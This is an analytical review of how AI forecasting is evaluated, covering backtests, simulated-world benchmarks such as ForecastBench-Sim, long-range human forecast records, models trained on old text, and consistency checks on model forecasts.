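| Backtest | What the models can read | Main remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| FABench | News archive and screened live web pages | Many models came out after the forecast date |
| Bench to the Future | Web pages saved before the questions resolved | Today's Google ranking decides which saved pages come first |
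| Hindcast | 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments | The choice of questions depends on the outcome |
| ForecastGym | Search results saved every two days while questions were open | Models can't run searches of their own |
| Forecast-Dojo | 18.8 million news articles, filtered by date | A wrong date on an article could let later news in |

ForecastGym and Forecast-Dojo contradict FABench's parity result. In ForecastGym, the market had a Brier score of 0.176 at the last forecast before each event, and the best of the four ranked models had 0.217. Ye, Wang and colleagues tested 12 models on 230 events in Forecast-Dojo, and all of them trailed the market.

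The most likely explanation is the quality of the markets. Half of the 33 questions that FABench took from Polymarket came from contracts with a total trading volume of about $10,400 or less. Forecast-Dojo accepted only markets with regular trading, whose prices should be harder to beat. AI agents wrote FABench's other 21 questions, which Wang and colleagues later matched to contracts, but only two resolve under exactly the same rule as their contract. FABench's 54 questions are also too few to distinguish parity from a modest gap in either direction. Matching a thinly traded market is still an achievement, but it is weak evidence of how AI would do against heavily traded ones.

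Hindcast shows how easily selection by outcome can return. Its builders wanted questions that Reddit users had discussed, so an AI judge checked how strongly the posts from before each market closed supported the side that later won. They kept only markets with strong support. Searching Reddit improved the Brier scores of eight of nine models, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 0.234 to 0.179. But Reddit had mostly been right on these questions, so any model that trusted it would do well. The result is little evidence of how models would do on questions where Reddit was confidently wrong, because the selection removed them. The models also made their forecasts the day before each market closed, which is easier than making the forecasts most clients would pay for.

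ForecastGym has the cleanest evidence of the five, because Tao and colleagues saved the search results for its 150 questions before anyone knew the outcomes. Gemini 3.8 Flash's Brier score varied by up to 0.043 depending on which of four search services supplied the results, while four models given the same results differed by only 0.027. A leaderboard where each system does its own searching may therefore rank search services as much as models.

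They also examined cases where the models did much worse than the market. An AI judge attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the models never saw as to information they misread. For one album, every search service returned projections of at most 46,000 first-week sales, while the market gave a 99% chance of more than 50,000. The album sold 61,000. The traders were probably following sales data that the search services don't index.

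To avoid testing models on answers they might have seen in training, Tao and colleagues had to plan the collection in advance and wait for the questions to resolve. Their question set also goes out of date as new models are released. They tested GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI released after the questions had resolved, but left it out of the ranking in case its training data included the answers.

Backtesting is of little use for questions about the distant future, because an evaluator can use only events that took place between the end of the model's training data and the present. OpenAI gives April 2026 as the training cutoff for GPT-6 Astra, so in December 2026 the longest horizon anyone can cleanly backtest on it is about eight months. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* also found that training cutoffs have been moving closer to release dates, which leaves even less history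 to test a new model on.

### Replaying a simulated world

An evaluator can generate outcomes on demand by running a simulated world forward. An American intelligence research agency proposed this for human forecasters in 2017. It planned to give them reports of Civilization games played by computers and score their answers by rerunning the games. ForecastBench-Sim, from Lee and colleagues, applies the idea to language models.

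They run a simulator up to a chosen moment and save its exact state. A program turns that state into a written report with the main statistics and a history of events so far. The models read the report and answer questions about what comes next. Then the simulator continues from the saved state 1,000 times, each time with different random numbers. If a city has an earthquake in 30 of the 1,000 replays, the estimated probability of an earthquake is 3%. The sampling error in such an estimate is at most about 1.6 percentage points.

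Knowing the probability makes a much better score possible. If the event has a true probability *q* and a model forecasts *f*, the expected Brier score is

(*f* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term is the part due to chance, like the 0.21 in the earlier example of a 70% event. Subtracting it leaves

Excess Brier score = (*f* − *q*)²

A model that assigns 90% probability to an event whose true probability is 70% has an excess score of 0.04. Scored against a single real outcome, the same forecast would get 0.01 if the event happened and 0.81 if it didn't. The event happens seven times in ten, so on any one question the model that wrongly assigns 90% would usually score better than one that correctly assigns 70%. Replaying a simulated world removes this luck, so a simulated question provides far more information than a real one.

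Replays also help with rare events, which almost never happen in a live test. Lee and colleagues use *q* to choose their rare events before looking at any single outcome, which avoids the forecaster's dilemma. For these questions, they use a version of the logarithmic score instead of the Brier score.

They tested the same 24 models on three simulators. Micropolis is the open-source release of the original SimCity, a city-building game, and runs here without a player. FreeCiv is a strategy game modeled on Civilization, in which five computer-controlled civilizations trade, fight and build. Starsim is a research tool that simulates how a disease spreads from person to person.

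### Rare events and growing errors

In Micropolis, every model overestimated the rare events. These events had an average probability of 1.5% in the replays, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. The models also overestimated rare events in FreeCiv, with average forecasts of 13% to 34% for events whose average true probability was 2%.

Part of this gap comes from how Lee and colleagues chose the questions. They picked events that were rare in the replays, which the models couldn't see. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who had only the written report would give some of those events a 10% or 20% chance, because the report made them look likelier than they were. A fairer comparison is with a base rate, the average probability of the same kind of event in the other simulated worlds, because the selection puts the base rate at a disadvantage too. In Micropolis, 16 of the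 24 models beat the base rate, but in FreeCiv only nine did. Those nine were the models that gave low probabilities to everything, which made their forecasts worse on likelier events. Many models seem to overestimate the probability of rare events, though probably by less than the averages suggest, and more capable models overestimated it less.

On FreeCiv's more likely events, no model beat the base rate. The best model had an average excess Brier score of 0.103, compared with 0.074 for the base rate. Lee and colleagues also revealed a fact about the next 30 turns, such as that one civilization had lost three cities, then asked some of the questions again. When the fact was relevant, the models usually moved their forecasts in the right direction, but they misjudged how far to move them. On average, their accuracy didn't improve.

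In all three simulators, the models' errors grew as they forecast further ahead. Lee and colleagues asked for these forecasts as a range of possible values instead of a single probability. In Micropolis, the average error in forecasts of quantities such as population and traffic rose from 0.028 at three game years to 0.050 at ten. In FreeCiv, the average error more than doubled between 30 and 150 turns ahead. In Starsim, the models forecast infections after a vaccination campaign in a region of 5,000 people, and the average error rose from 153 people at 20 days to 191 at 40.

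Real-world forecasts also get worse at longer horizons, but it is hard to say how much of that decline is due to chance. The simulated errors here already exclude the randomness of the replays, so their rise means the models fell further behind the ideal forecast. Some of that growing gap may still come from details of the saved state that are missing from the report and matter more as time passes. Errors on the yes-or-no questions in Micropolis did not rise this way, which Lee and colleagues attribute to a different mix of questions at each horizon.

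The models' most consistent mistake was to set their upper estimates too low. In FreeCiv, at 150 turns ahead, outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentile 55.8% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from well-calibrated forecasts. Most quantities in the game grow quickly after the report ends, and the models didn't allow for enough growth.

Lee and colleagues then looked for the same mistake outside the simulator. They gave 28 models historical data on measles in American states between 1928 and 1962 and asked for forecasts within each season. At 20 weeks ahead, cases exceeded the forecasts' 75th percentile 82.3% of the time, and every model erred in the same direction. This is the best evidence so far that a simulator can reveal a fault that also appears in real forecasts. But it is one comparison between two processes in which growth feeds on itself, so it gives less reason to expect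 the same error for things that grow slowly, such as a country's population.

### From simulated worlds to the real one

A perfect score in ForecastBench-Sim may be impossible. The replays start from the complete saved game, but the models get only the report, which for FreeCiv doesn't include a map, so some of the measured error comes from missing information. In Starsim, Lee and colleagues could check how much this mattered by putting the report's numbers into the standard equations for an epidemic. Only seven of the 24 models beat those equations at forecasting infections without a vaccine, so most could have done better with the information they had.

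They also ran the models at the lowest reasoning setting available and without tools. A model that could write and run a small epidemic simulation might do far better. The results describe models answering quickly from a page of text, a very different setup from the specialized systems at the top of the live leaderboards.

The simulators are also much simpler than the world, and all three are public. A model may have been trained on the rules of Civilization and years of players' advice. Lee and colleagues can generate new cities and games, which keeps the answers secret, but a developer could still train a model to be good at SimCity. They suggest withholding some of a simulator's rules, so that a model would have to work out how an unfamiliar world behaves.

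The most direct test of a simulated benchmark is whether it ranks models in the same order as live benchmarks. On a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation, the simulated ranking scores 0.90 against Metaculus's leaderboard and 0.86 against Prophet Arena's, but only 0.37 against ForecastBench's. Market prices may explain some of the disagreement, because they let weak models score nearly as well as strong ones on ForecastBench, but Lee and colleagues haven't established the reason.

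Even the high figures should be discounted somewhat, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. The simulated scores also agree at 0.86 with general measures of capability, which combine results from many tests unrelated to forecasting. After Lee and colleagues adjusted for general capability, the agreement fell to 0.59 with Metaculus, 0.67 with Prophet Arena and −0.25 with ForecastBench, and all three margins of error include zero. A developer who wants to know which of two models forecasts better may learn little more from ForecastBench-Sim than from a ranking of general capability.

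Simulation is more useful for finding specific faults, such as upper limits that are too low, and possibly for correcting them. A simulator can supply as many questions as a training run needs and score the forecasts immediately. Lee and colleagues haven't yet tested whether learning to forecast simulated cities also improves a model's forecasts of real events.

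## Whether short-range accuracy carries over to distant questions

No AI system has a record on questions that took ten years to resolve, because language models have been able to forecast usefully for only a few years. Anyone who relies on an AI forecast for 2040 is therefore assuming that accuracy over weeks and months carries over to decades. In ForecastBench-Sim, the models' errors grew as the forecasts extended further ahead, which gives some reason to doubt that assumption.

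The argument for carry-over is that much forecasting skill is general. A good forecaster finds out how often similar things have happened, adjusts for what is different this time, and changes the estimate by a sensible amount when news arrives. These habits, and an understanding of how risk accumulates over time, are as useful for a question about 2040 as for one about next month. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a nuclear war with a 1% chance each year. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one war in a century is 63.4%. Adding the yearly risks wrongly gives 100%, and averaging them wrongly gives 1%.

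Short-range accuracy may not carry over to distant questions, partly because long-range forecasters get less feedback. Someone who forecasts next month's events can learn from hundreds of outcomes a year, while someone who makes ten-year forecasts gets three or four rounds of results in a career. The world also has more time to change over a decade, which can make base rates out of date. Distant questions may also require different knowledge. Knowing how a central bank's committee voted last month helps predict its next decision, but is almost no help in predicting interest rates in 2040.

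Errors can also compound. Suppose an outcome in 2040 requires five steps, each with an 80% chance once the previous one has happened. The chance of all five is 33%. A forecaster who gives each step 90% is ten points too high each time, but ends up with 59% for the outcome.

### Falling accuracy and changing ranks

Almost everyone accepts that accuracy falls as the forecast horizon grows, but the best forecasters over a few months may still be the best over decades. If everyone gets worse at the same rate, their ranking stays the same, and a short-range leaderboard is still a good guide to whom to ask about 2040.

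Falling accuracy at longer range does little harm if forecasters allow for it. A well-calibrated forecaster who knows less about a distant event moves closer to the base rate, which makes the forecast less informative but not misleading. The forecast can mislead if the forecaster is as confident about the next ten years as about the next ten days. For anyone choosing between forecasters, it is a worse problem if their ranking changes at longer range, because relying on the short-range record would then mean choosing the wrong one.

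### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

The best human evidence comes from forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997. He could not score the last of them until 2022. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly to give the forecasters a "sporting chance". They compared experts on each subject with well-educated people from other fields.

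The Brier scores below include a base-rate forecast that has the benefit of hindsight, which makes it a demanding standard.

| Subject and horizon | Share that happened | Base-rate forecast | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
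| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The scores in every column get worse with time, partly because more events happen in 25 years than in five, which moves the outcomes closer to an even split. Comparing the scores with the base-rate column removes most of this effect. On nuclear weapons, the experts still had half the error of the base-rate forecast at 25 years. On borders, forecasters had about a third less error than the base rate at 5 and 10 years, but only about an eighth less at 25.

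The same difference appears in discrimination, measured as the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to commentators by Tetlock and colleagues, reports that the nuclear experts scored 0.98 at five years and 0.97 at 25, while the non-experts fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, both groups fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

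Accuracy fell at very different speeds on nuclear proliferation and border changes as the horizon lengthened. The ranking of forecasters held up better than accuracy did, since the nuclear experts led non-experts at every horizon and their lead in discrimination grew. This supports carry-over within a subject but not between subjects, because the border experts had no advantage over non-experts at any horizon. The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that expertise helps most when the causes of an event are regular enough to learn but not obvious to everyone. A country needs certain materials and motives to build a bomb, whereas borders change for many unrelated reasons.

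The nuclear result depends on just three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues compared experts with non-experts using a statistical test on 126 combinations of country, year and horizon, and got a p-value below 0.001. The evidence is much weaker than the p-value indicates, because only ten of the 126 combinations involved an event that happened, and five of those ten were Pakistan's.

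The experts' lead also depended on events that could have turned out differently. They gave Iran a 52% chance of becoming a nuclear power within 25 years. If it had become one, their lead would have grown slightly, but a wider arms race in the Middle East would have narrowed it. In 1997 the experts put the chance of a nuclear war within ten years at 5%, compared with 13% for the non-experts. A nuclear war before 2007 would have made the experts look worse than the non-experts.

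A good short-range record may not help with the most distant questions. Experts put the probability of nuclear war within 100 years at 40% on average, and non-experts put it at 42%. The better forecasters had no distinctive view, so knowing their record did not help in choosing between estimates.

### Why longer questions can look easier

In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser looked for old long-range forecasts to score for Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, because the grantmaker uses such forecasts in its own decisions. He found little that he could learn from. Many forecasts were too vague to score, such as one from 1964 that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Others were precise but hard to check. One from 1980 was that 400 cities would pass a million people by 2000, but the available sources gave figures for other years.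 Hardly any forecasts came with probabilities, and there was usually no simple forecasting method to compare them with, so a high success rate might only mean that the forecasts were easy.

In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the forum user niplav analyzed about 45,000 forecasts from Metaculus and a similar number from PredictionBook, an older site for hobbyists, with horizons from a day to ten years. The correlation between horizon and Brier score was 0.02 on one site and −0.02 on the other, so forecasts made long in advance looked about as accurate as those made shortly before the outcome.

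This is probably because people ask different questions about the distant future. Someone writing a one-week question may pick a close football match, while a ten-year question may ask about something dramatic that almost certainly won't happen. When niplav compared forecasts on the same question, the ones made closer to resolution were generally more accurate. Estimates of the horizon at which forecasts become no better than chance ranged from less than a day to many times the age of the universe, depending on the grouping and the curve, so there is no single figure for how far ahead people can predict.

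Muehlhauser found a useful comparison in an unpublished report by the Good Judgment Project. About 375 days before questions closed, ordinary forecasters were roughly no better than chance at picking the right side, while superforecasters were substantially better. The superforecasters were about as accurate then as they were 125 days before closing. In the last days, nearly everyone was right. Skill made the most difference when forecasters had the least news, much as some models in Prophet Arena beat the market early and lost to it late. The comparison covers about a year, which is much less than a decade, but it shows the opposite of what one would expect if short-range skill disappeared on more distant questions.

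Economic data allow tests over longer periods. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Lunsford and West (2026) tested six statistical models on annual data for ten variables across countries. Simple models were reasonably well calibrated 10 and 25 years ahead. For variables that tend to return to an average, one good choice was a model in which each year's value moves part of the way back. A random walk, which forecasts no change with a range that widens over time, was a good choice for variables without that tendency.

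This shows that forecasts can express uncertainty accurately over 25 years, but it is weaker evidence that they are useful. In a random walk, the range of likely outcomes grows with the square root of the horizon, so it is five times as wide at 25 years as at one. A range that wide can be perfectly calibrated and still include both a boom and decades of stagnation.

### Short-range records and views of 2100

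There is no long-range record for judging forecasts of catastrophes that may never happen, so the Forecasting Research Institute hoped that short-range accuracy could show whose views to trust. In 2022, its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity over periods up to 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the institute scored the forecasts on those questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

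Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, but individually they did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and continuing the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that all correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risks were close to zero.

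Accurate forecasters disagreed about the distant future as much as inaccurate ones did, so their records couldn't settle who was right. This doesn't show that skill fails to carry over, because nobody knows the right answers for 2100. The test was also weak. A score based on 38 questions is a noisy measure of ability, and noise pulls any correlation towards zero. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations, so there was little difference in skill to compare. More questions resolve in 2030.

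### What ForecastBench can show so far

ForecastBench could eventually measure how AI accuracy changes as questions get more distant. For each dataset question, Karger and colleagues ask for forecasts at eight horizons: 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, and one, three, five and ten years. The data series, the forecaster and the starting date stay the same across horizons, which avoids most of the problem that niplav found.

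Only forecasts at the first five horizons have come due. The earliest three-year forecasts were made in July 2024 by models that are already obsolete, such as GPT-4 Turbo, and will resolve in July 2027. A system that first entered in June 2026 has no dataset score for horizons longer than six months. Good Judgment also notes that the longer-range questions are still pending.

Even if the longer forecasts were due, the published Brier Index would not show a general decline in accuracy over longer horizons. ForecastBench subtracts each question's estimated difficulty, so if every forecaster does worse at one year than at one week, the adjustment removes the difference. Adjusted scores can still show whether forecasters' ranking changes, but measuring the decline requires raw scores.

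Even within one data series, a longer horizon doesn't always make a question harder. A forecaster in July can be almost certain that Abbeville will be colder in 180 days, because it will be January. The chance that it will be colder in a year is close to 50%. Average accuracy over many such questions could therefore rise and fall with the calendar, even if the forecaster's skill stayed the same.

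Accuracy may depend as much on a question's subject as on how far away its outcome is. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested four models on 150 questions from the first half of 2025, 25 in each of six subjects. Without any news articles, GPT-5 picked the right side on 84% of geopolitics questions but only 52% of sports questions. Some of that gap may come from how lopsided the outcomes were in each subject. The models' ranking also changed from subject to subject, though with 25 questions in each, many of those changes amount to one or two answers. An overall score can therefore be a poor guide to accuracy on any particular subject, including the ones that matter most for 2040.

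### Models that have read only old text

Evaluators could ask a model trained only on text from 1930 or earlier to forecast the Second World War. They already know the next 90 years of outcomes, so they could score its long-range forecasts immediately. A clean backtest on a current model, by contrast, covers only a few months.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained such a model on text from before 1931. They measured how improbable nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were under the model. Improbability rose for events after 1930, most of all for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a similar test on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. For models trained on old text, improbability rose for events after their cutoffs, while for a modern model it stayed fairly flat across the centuries.

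The levelling off is in how surprising the model finds a text, which is different from how well it forecasts, so it does not show that foresight stops getting worse after a few decades. A sentence about transistors is improbable to a model from 1930 partly because the word is absent from its training data, even if the model would predict that electronics will improve. The event lists also contain only things that happened, so the forecaster's dilemma applies here too. A fair test would use yes-or-no questions with both kinds of outcome and score the model's probabilities. Levine and colleagues plan to measure how forecasting declines at longer horizons, but the evidence so far is mostly anecdotal. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that the model's answers treat a second world war as unlikely and describe 2026 as a world of steamships and railroads.

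Models with a series of training cutoffs would allow a better experiment. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces Polish models trained on text from before 1918, lists several such families. One of them, ChronoGPT, has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024, trained only on text available by then. Researchers could ask the 1999, 2009 and 2019 versions the same questions about 2024, which would give horizons of 25, 15 and 5 years. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) introduces versions that can follow instructions, which makes it practical to ask them for probabilities. The paper describes the accuracy of such models as a conservative lower bound.

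These experiments need a careful baseline. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar V (2026) asked models about past American economic growth and gave them only a date. Models that couldn't have known the answers still scored up to 0.64 on the discrimination measure that Tetlock and colleagues used, because the date alone allowed some good guesses. A score of 0.70 on such questions would therefore show much less knowledge than a baseline of 0.5 suggests.

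Two other problems with testing models trained only on old text are harder to fix. These models have far less to learn from than current ones, so their errors may be a poor guide to how GPT-6 Astra will do on questions equally far ahead. People who write the questions today also know which subjects turned out to matter. They will think to ask a model trained on text up to 1930 about atomic weapons, but may not think to ask about airships, which people at the time expected to become widespread.

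### Conditional questions

Evaluators can also test whether accuracy carries over to new kinds of question, such as conditional ones, without waiting decades. Conditional questions are about how likely one event is if another happens, such as a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election. Most judgments about the distant future are conditional, since what happens by 2040 depends on choices nobody has made yet.

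A conditional forecast should equal the probability that both events happen, divided by the probability of the condition. If the Democrats have a 50% chance of winning, and there is a 10% chance that they win and a crash follows, the forecast for a crash given a win should be 20%. If they lose, evaluators can't score the forecast, so building a track record takes more questions.

Alexander writes that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions around late 2025 and found that it did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The models seemed not to fully understand the questions. This is evidence that forecasting skill doesn't automatically carry over, even to similar questions. But those models are now a year old. The researchers Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement, thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions,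 and were preparing a new test.

Success on conditional questions still wouldn't show that AI can predict the effects of a policy. For example, a bad economy might help the Democrats win and then continue after the election. A crash would be more likely if they won, even if their winning did nothing to cause it.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Good forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, often over just a year or two. Distance in time can't explain these mistakes, so they test whether forecasting skill carries over to an unfamiliar and fast-changing subject. Todd (2026) lists many examples, including several of his own mistakes, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

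| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, as measured by the evaluator METR | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
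| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The most striking miss concerned the Millennium Problems, seven mathematics questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one that year. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November.

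If an event happens after a forecaster gave it a 5% chance, that alone proves little, because a calibrated forecaster who gives 5% to twenty events should expect one of them to happen. Suppose a rival had given the same event a 30% chance, six times as high. Someone who had thought there was a 10% chance that the rival had the better method should now raise that to 40%. This is a large change, but the original forecaster's method is still more likely to be the better one.

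A run of misses in the same direction is stronger evidence than a single miss. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the results that AI achieved on three benchmarks, and 2.3% to its gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 if they were independent, but they aren't, because faster AI progress would make all of them more likely. However closely they are linked, the chance of all four can't be higher than 2.3%, or about 1 in 43, which is the chance of the least likely one. This evidence should be discounted somewhat because a surprising group of questions is easier to find after looking through 38 of them. The same forecasters expected too much progress on hydrogen and carbon capture.

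Repeated misses in the same direction are even harder to excuse. Forecasters who learn fully from last year's mistake shouldn't miss in a predictable direction the next year. Their median estimate should be too low about half the time, so the chance of it being too low five years in a row would be 1 in 32. Alexander writes that forecasters have underestimated AI every year, though he adds that some experts don't think there is a problem.

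Todd thinks he can explain his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so his forecasts often fell between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly benchmark scores rise once they leave the bottom of the scale, where a move from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a move from 10% to 20%. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved. He could do this in less than a year because he got feedback quickly, which isn't possible with ten-year forecasts.

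Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, described very rapid progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the scenario's creators, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised the figure to about 75%. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that influential forecasts greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can do. According to Naam, extrapolations from METR's benchmark give task lengths 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those in Google's. Todd correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth so far. Underestimates of AI progress are clearest for benchmarks, mathematics and revenue, so a forecaster who raises every forecast to correct for them could easily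 overestimate practical use.

Which forecasters to trust can depend on the subject, even at short range. Superforecasters have the best record in geopolitics, but Todd found that they and the public underestimated AI the most. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave the four AI results an average probability of 9.7%, while subject experts gave 24.6%, even though the two groups were equally accurate over all 38 questions. This difference on AI matters for questions about 2040 on subjects from employment to war, because their answers may depend on how fast AI improves.

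### Why long-range records stay thin

Asking many more long-range questions helps less than one might expect, because questions about the same decade share its surprises. If the results on any two questions have a correlation of ρ, then *n* questions carry as much information as this number of independent ones:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

If each pair of questions has a correlation of 0.1, 100 questions are equivalent to 100/10.9, or about 9, independent ones. With 1,000 questions the number rises to 9.9, and it stays below 10 however many the evaluator adds.

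Nine questions are too few to tell good forecasters apart. If the difference between two forecasters' Brier scores has a standard deviation of 0.15 from question to question, as in the earlier illustration, their average scores would have to differ by about 0.10 to reach two standard errors. That is about six times the superforecasters' lead over AI at the start of 2026. Forecasts from many starting dates would help, because unexpected events differ from decade to decade, but collecting live forecasts over ten separate decades takes a century.

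An expert who did well in 1997 might still have been giving advice in 2022, when Tetlock could score the last of the 25-year forecasts. But an AI system that makes a ten-year forecast in December 2026 will be long out of date when the forecast is scored in 2036. The scores could still show whether the systems that were most accurate on six-month forecasts in 2026 were also most accurate on ten-year ones, which would help people judge the short-range records of the systems in use in 2036. Evaluators can make that comparison only if they collect the ten-year forecasts now.

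## Checks that can be run before a distant question resolves

Nobody can score a forecast about 2040 yet, but evaluators can look for signs that it is wrong. They can compare it with the same forecaster's answers to related questions or with other people's forecasts, watch how it changes over time, or score predictions of nearer events that bear on it. A forecaster who is badly wrong about 2040 can pass all of these checks, so evaluators need to know which mistakes each one can catch.

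### Consistency between related forecasts

A forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup but a 40% chance of getting through the group stage must be wrong about at least one of those probabilities, though the check can't show which.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 gave consistent answers to several versions of 380 forecasting questions. A model's probabilities that women will and won't hold over half the seats in the US Senate in 2035 must add up to 100%. A reworded question should get the same answer. The predicted world record for the 100 metres can't get slower from one year to the next. Conditional forecasts must satisfy Bayes' rule, which says that the chance of A given B, times the chance of B, equals the chance of B given A, times the chance of A.

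GPT-4 had "strong" violations on 10.9% of the negation tests, 12.5% of the rewordings, 16.0% of the tests over time and 58.8% of the Bayes' rule tests. The threshold for Bayes' rule was stricter, which inflates the last figure relative to the others. The probabilities in a negation pair had to add up to more than 20 points above or below 100% to count as a strong violation, but for Bayes' rule a gap of just over 4 points between P(A|B)P(B) and P(B|A)P(A) was enough.

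The method also works on systems that people can't grade. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine far stronger than any human, and found positions where rotating or mirroring the board changed its estimate of the winning chances by up to 69 percentage points, even though the positions were equivalent. Errors this large were very rare, but they show that a system can play better than any human and still be inconsistent in some positions.

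Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate has to be tested with data. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested ten consistency rules on forecasters built from eight language models. It measured each violation by the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading against the forecasts. For example, if a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the presidency, a bettor can sell a $1 contract on each for a total of $1.20 and pay out at most $1. The actual measure uses a logarithmic market, which penalizes errors near 0% and 100% more heavily. Giving an event 89% and its opposite 1% is more than five times as bad as giving them 50% and 60%, though both totals miss 100% by ten points.

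The table shows how strongly inconsistency on some of the rules correlated with the forecasters' Brier scores. A correlation of 1 would mean the measure predicted accuracy perfectly. The last column shows how a forecaster who answers 50% to every question does on the rules.

| Rule | Questions from forecasting platforms | Questions written from news | Constant 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 | Passes |
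| A reworded question gets the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 | Passes |
| "A and B" stays within the limits set by A and B | 0.68 | 0.54 | Passes |
| A, times B given A, equals "A and B" | 0.92 | 0.71 | Fails |
| The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | Fails |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 | Passes seven |

A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten rules without knowing anything about the world. This forecaster fails both conditional rules, which had the strongest correlations with accuracy in the table, because 50% of 50% is 25%, not 50%. But a forecaster who treated every event as an independent coin flip and multiplied correctly would pass all ten rules and still have a Brier score of 0.25 on the basic questions.

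The correlations may partly reflect general ability, because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38 on the two question sets, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for all ten rules. Paleka and colleagues also wrote 3,000 consistency checks about events up to 2028. Using these to rank forecasters assumes that the link between consistency and accuracy holds over years, but the evidence comes from questions that resolved within a few months.

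### Making forecasts consistent

Paleka and colleagues tried to improve a model's forecasts by replacing them with the nearest set that no bettor could exploit. This made the model more consistent on the rules they corrected, but did not reliably improve its accuracy or its consistency on other rules. Fluri and colleagues had seen a similar result when they told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

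Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) got a better result in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. For each ForecastBench question, they had an AI model write related ones, such as its opposite or a version with a higher threshold. GPT-5.1 researched and answered each question in the group separately. A smaller model they had trained for this then read all the group's answers and the reasoning behind them, and revised the probabilities.

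The separate answers were still very inconsistent. GPT-5.1's forecasts for an event and its opposite typically added up to a total about 22 points away from 100%, and the revision cut this gap to about 7. Violations fell by 82% to 90%, depending on the rule. On 1,587 test questions from May to July 2026, the Brier score fell from 0.152 to 0.138, an improvement of 9.3%.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of ordering between thresholds |
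|---|---|---|
| Trained model reads forecasts and reasoning | −9.3% | −83% |
| Average of ten runs on the same question | −6.6% | −53% |
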